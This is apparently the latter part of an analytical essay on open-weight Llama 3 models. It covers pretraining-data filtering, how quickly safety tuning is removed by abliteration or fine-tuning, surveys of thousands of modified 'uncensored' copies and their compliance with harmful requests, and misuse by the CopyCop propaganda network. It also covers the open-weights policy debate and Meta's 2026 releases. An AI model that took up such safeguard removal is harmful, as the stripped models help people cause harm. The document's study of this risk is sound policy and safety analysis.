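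However, when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it well. Adding another safeguard after training helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. This may matter less than it seems, since a person who can find the right passage can also read it. Filtering is also better suited to specialised facts than to harms such as harassment or simple fraud, which a model can help with using only everyday knowledge. Developers have to filter the data before pretraining, so Meta can't add this protection to Llama 3 now.

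Filtering also seems to work for models of proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving viral proteins out of the training data made models worse at tasks involving those proteins without harming performance on others. The paper calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and also trained the model at regular intervals to get worse at predicting some of the removed text. For their largest model, with about a billion parameters, matching an unfiltered model at predicting medical articles then took 20 times as much fine-tuning text as with filtering alone. For the smallest, it took three times as much, so the method may work even better on models larger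 than these. General performance suffered little, though the model lost somewhat more of its biology knowledge than with filtering alone.

Even with the twentyfold increase, the model caught up after about 2 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of its pretraining data. This is far less than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, but the tests differ, and a model may learn to predict medical prose long before it can answer difficult questions about it. Glarou and Jaggi have not yet tried the method on a model as large as even the smaller Llama 3, or on knowledge that is actually dangerous.

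## Modified copies in use and the dispute over open weights

Removing the safety tuning is so cheap that many people have done it. It is harder to find out what they do with the modified copies, because nobody else can see how a person uses a model on their own machine. The best-documented case of such use involves a Russian propaganda network.

### CopyCop's articles

CopyCop is a covert network that runs fake news websites, mainly to weaken Western support for Ukraine. The security company Recorded Future (2025), in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, attributes the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from Russian military intelligence. Its analysts think the network uses modified copies of Llama 3 8B to write many of its articles.

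Their evidence includes published articles that still contained remarks by the model, including a statement that its knowledge ended in January 2023. Dougan also mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama at a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, where he said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train models on. In a French television interview, he showed a script that called Ollama, software for running models locally. The Washington Post and the US Treasury had also reported that Russian military intelligence helped pay for his AI servers.

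Recorded Future considers it "very likely" that the network runs uncensored models on its own servers. It names two modified copies of Llama 3 8B as "likely" in use, but later in the report describes one of them as only "potentially" in use. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because the analysts chose these two as the most popular copies fitting Dougan's description and found no trace of either in the articles. They also call the underlying model Llama 3.1, although the training cutoff they cite, March 2023, is that of the original Llama 3 8B.

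CopyCop set up at least 300 websites in 2025. The analysts rate its reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content that stays in a single community, to six, for content that provokes a policy response or violence. CopyCop's stories routinely reach three or four, spreading across several platforms or into the mainstream media, and the network has reached five before.

These scores are little evidence about Llama 3, however, because they apply to the network's invented scandals. Friendly influencers spread these stories, many of which rely on deepfakes and fake witnesses. The AI-written articles are mostly rewritten news that makes the fake sites look like real newspapers. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, 29 had published only this rewritten news, and Recorded Future gives no readership figures for it.

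It is also unclear how much the network gained from removing the safety tuning. Most models will rewrite a news story, though perhaps not with the slant Dougan wanted. Running the model privately may have mattered more, since no AI company could see the requests or close the account. The modified copies also seem to have caused problems. The analysts suspect that these copies follow instructions less reliably, and the operators published some confused replies by mistake.

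### How many copies there are

Two research teams have tried to count the modified copies on Hugging Face. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched for repositories whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" and "abliterated", and found 8,608 by September 2025. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, mapped which models people had made from which others, and from what training data, then used a program to infer which ones lacked safeguards. The program identified 11,598.

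Neither total is limited to distinct models stripped of safety tuning. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which also describes many models whose makers did not remove the refusals. About three quarters of the models that Lin and colleagues found are compressed copies of others, made to run on smaller computers. Their list also includes models that never had safeguards, among them the most downloaded one, Mistral 7B.

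Llama accounts for about half of each collection. Sokhansanj attributed 4,386 repositories, or 51%, to Llama. Lin and colleagues found that 2,820 of the 5,294 models with a configuration file, or 53%, used the Llama architecture. That figure may overstate Meta's share, since other developers have built models on the same architecture. Both figures cover several generations of Llama, so neither shows how many copies came from the April 2024 release.

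Both teams also tested whether such models comply with harmful requests. In Sokhansanj's test of 50 requests, 20 modified models complied with 80.0% on average and five unmodified ones with 19.2%. The modified Llama models were among the least compliant of the 20. Lin and colleagues found average compliance of 69.29% for models without safeguards and 23.12% for models with them. These averages compare different sets of models, but Lin and colleagues also compared some modified models with their originals. Abliteration raised compliance from 12.51% to 68.03%, and training on harmful or refusal-free text raised it from 20.61% to 77.58%.

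The researchers counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, so a nonsensical answer could have counted. But when GPT-4o rated the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, the abliterated models averaged 4.32 and the originals 1.52. So the replies were mostly not gibberish, although nobody checked whether the instructions in them would work.

### From downloads to harm

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had removed the safeguards from Llama 3.3, a later model in the family, in less than ten minutes and without specialist hardware. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), which reprinted the story, the modified model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. The creator of the software the Financial Times used said that people had made more than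 3,500 modified models with it, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times.

Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company told the newspaper that Meta assesses its open models' capabilities before release and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk. The policy, as this person described it, concerns whether a model is dangerous enough for the removal of its safeguards to matter. That is separate from the newspaper's finding that the safeguards can be removed.

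Download figures cannot settle that either, since one user may account for many downloads. Sokhansanj recorded 43 million downloads across the whole collection, only slightly more than the 38 million for a single unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. People also have many reasons to want models that don't refuse, including fiction, security research and irritation with false refusals. Lin and colleagues examined 229 GitHub programs that use models without safeguards and judged only 14 to be designed for malicious purposes. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling with sexual or otherwise offensive content, and one imitated Hitler.

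The commercial services they found were more worrying. Of the 52 websites they traced to such models, ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, ran a modified Llama 3 8B, one of the two copies that Recorded Future suspects CopyCop of using. Some role-play prompts on the service reportedly involved child sexual abuse. Muah.AI had begun removing them, but users found ways around its rules.

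These cases became known because the operators published their articles or ran a public website. Private misuse leaves much less for researchers to find, so the known cases are a poor guide to the total harm. For the same reason, the lack of a known catastrophe is only modest evidence that the copies are harmless.

### The arguments over releasing weights

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended open release on the Dwarkesh Podcast the day Llama 3 came out, and again that July in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. When the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that anyone can fine-tune the safeguards away, Zuckerberg agreed that people acting in bad faith would try, and he did not claim that the safeguards would hold.

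His main argument was that it might be as dangerous for one institution to have far stronger AI than everyone else as for everyone to have it. He worried most about an untrustworthy government or company getting ahead. He compared AI to open-source software, which becomes more secure because many people inspect it and everybody can install the fixes. If AI spreads the same way, he argued, banks and hospitals will have strong AI to protect them, and attackers with weaker AI will succeed less often. In the letter he added that hostile states would probably steal closed models anyway.

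He told Patel, however, that Meta had not committed to releasing everything and would hold a model back after some "qualitative change" in what it could do. Asked for an example, he said the question was which harms Meta would be unable to mitigate. This test is hard to apply to open weights, because the mitigation he described for Llama 2 was training it not to help with violence, and users can undo that training. He conceded that defences against biological weapons might not keep up with attacks, and mentioned leaving some knowledge out of the training data.

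Critics replied that a release cannot be undone, so the only check left would be to monitor what people run on their own computers. They also thought the comparison with software was misleading, because people who run a web server install fixes to keep it secure, while a person who wants a model to help with a crime does not want to make it safer.

They also objected that defenders can rely on stronger AI only if attackers don't have the same model. And if rivals can steal any model, that is a reason to improve security at AI companies and perhaps to think harder about which models to build.

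Some of these critics thought it was reasonable to release the 8B and 70B models and expected no catastrophe from them. They worried about the precedent, and that Meta praised openness in general terms without saying at what point it would stop releasing model weights.

### Marginal risk

Much of this disagreement depends on what a release is compared with. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, proposes assessing marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond that of search engines, closed models and other existing tools. An analyst would name a specific threat, work out how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it, and then ask what risk open models add and how hard it would be to defend against. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was too incomplete to establish the marginal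 risk of open models.

The US government reached a similar view. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which recommended against restricting open weights for the time being. It also recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, decide in advance what would count as a warning sign, and be ready to impose restrictions later.

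A model that reveals the lethal dose of a poison, as in the Financial Times test, has clearly lost its safeguards, but the dose is in published toxicology references, so the answer adds almost nothing to what was already available. CopyCop gained more, since it got cheap text in several languages. But it could have hired writers or used another model, and its success depends far more on the people who spread its stories.

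If each new model is only a little more capable than the last open one, its marginal risk is small, but a long series of such releases can add up to a risk that nobody would have accepted in one step. A government that judges releases by marginal risk therefore also needs a fixed limit, or at least an older baseline.

### When removable safeguards start to matter

The answer depends on the type of harm. An 8B model already writes well enough for propaganda, sexual role-play and simple scams, and the cases above suggest that people are using modified copies for at least the first two. Safety tuning could not have stopped a determined user for long here. The harm from these uses is real, but other tools can do much the same.

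Weapons are different because a useful answer must be correct and requires knowledge that is hard to find. Meta's July 2024 study found no significant uplift from its 70B and 405B models, and none of the observed cases contradicts that finding. So the critics who expected no catastrophe from Llama 3 seem to have been right so far.

This reassurance applies to models of 2024. According to The Irish Times, open models have tended to close the gap with the best closed ones within six to twelve months. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. If the pattern held, an open-weight model would match that ability between October 2026 and April 2027. Users might be able to remove its refusals within a day, since the creator of the removal software says he stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within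 90 minutes of its release.

### Whether one company's restraint would help

Defenders of open release often say that if Meta withheld its models, people would use someone else's. For small models this is largely true. Mistral 7B, which Lin and colleagues describe as having no moderation mechanisms, came out in September 2023, seven months before Llama 3. People who modify models also switch readily between model families. Sokhansanj found that Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, made up 16.6% of the modified repositories created before March 2025 and 32.1% of those created afterwards. If Meta had never released Llama 3 8B, CopyCop would probably have found a substitute, perhaps a slightly worse one.

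The argument is weaker for the most capable models, because few companies can afford to train them and fewer still give them away. A company that withholds what would be the best open model delays when anyone can run one that good. Even a delay of some months could be worthwhile if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses that the model would expose. If every developer decides that its own restraint is pointless because of the others, none of them will show any, which is an argument for a rule that binds them all.

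### California's attempt at a rule

The most prominent attempt at such a rule in 2024 was SB 1047, a California bill that dealt directly with modified copies. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage.

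This duty extended to copies that other people had altered. If someone fine-tuned a covered model using fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations, the law would have treated the result as a derivative of the original, and the first developer would still have had to guard against its misuse. The person who modified the model would have become responsible for it as a new developer only if the fine-tuning exceeded that amount and cost more than $10 million. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its 405B model from scratch. Removing a model's refusals, which took Volkov minutes on a single processor, would have used far less than the limit.

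The bill made some allowances for open weights. It required developers to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, but not copies held by others. It also applied a version of the marginal risk standard by excluding harms caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. None of the Llama 3 models would have been covered, since even the 405B was trained with well under the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

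The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It does not include SB 1047's duty to prevent misuse of altered copies.

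### What Meta releases in late 2026

Meta still publishes weights, but not those of its most advanced model. In August 2026, it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a home computer, under a permissive licence (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). In September, it launched Muse Spark 1.3 but would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

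On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model. It is the earlier Muse Spark 1.2 under a new name, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows. Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta cited security and performance as the reasons.

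This policy fits parts of Zuckerberg's 2024 argument better than releasing everything at once would have. If defenders need stronger AI than attackers, it makes sense to keep the strongest model on Meta's servers and give away an older one. Meta also learns how people use a model while it is hosted, but because the safeguards are still in place, Meta learns much less about what people could do with a modified copy.

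Meta explains the October release in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It wants people to be free to run advanced models at home, and it says open models help safety research. The word "US" in the title presumably allows that some Chinese models may be as good or better. If they are, the marginal risk is smaller than the model's size suggests.

Meta also writes that it gave the model additional safety training because open weights raise considerations of their own, and that the model met the release thresholds in the company's framework for severe risks. The extra training should help with ordinary users, but it will help against people willing to modify the weights only if it is much harder to remove than Llama 3's was. The announcement recommends software for tuning the model further but does not mention any test of how well the safety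 training resists removal.
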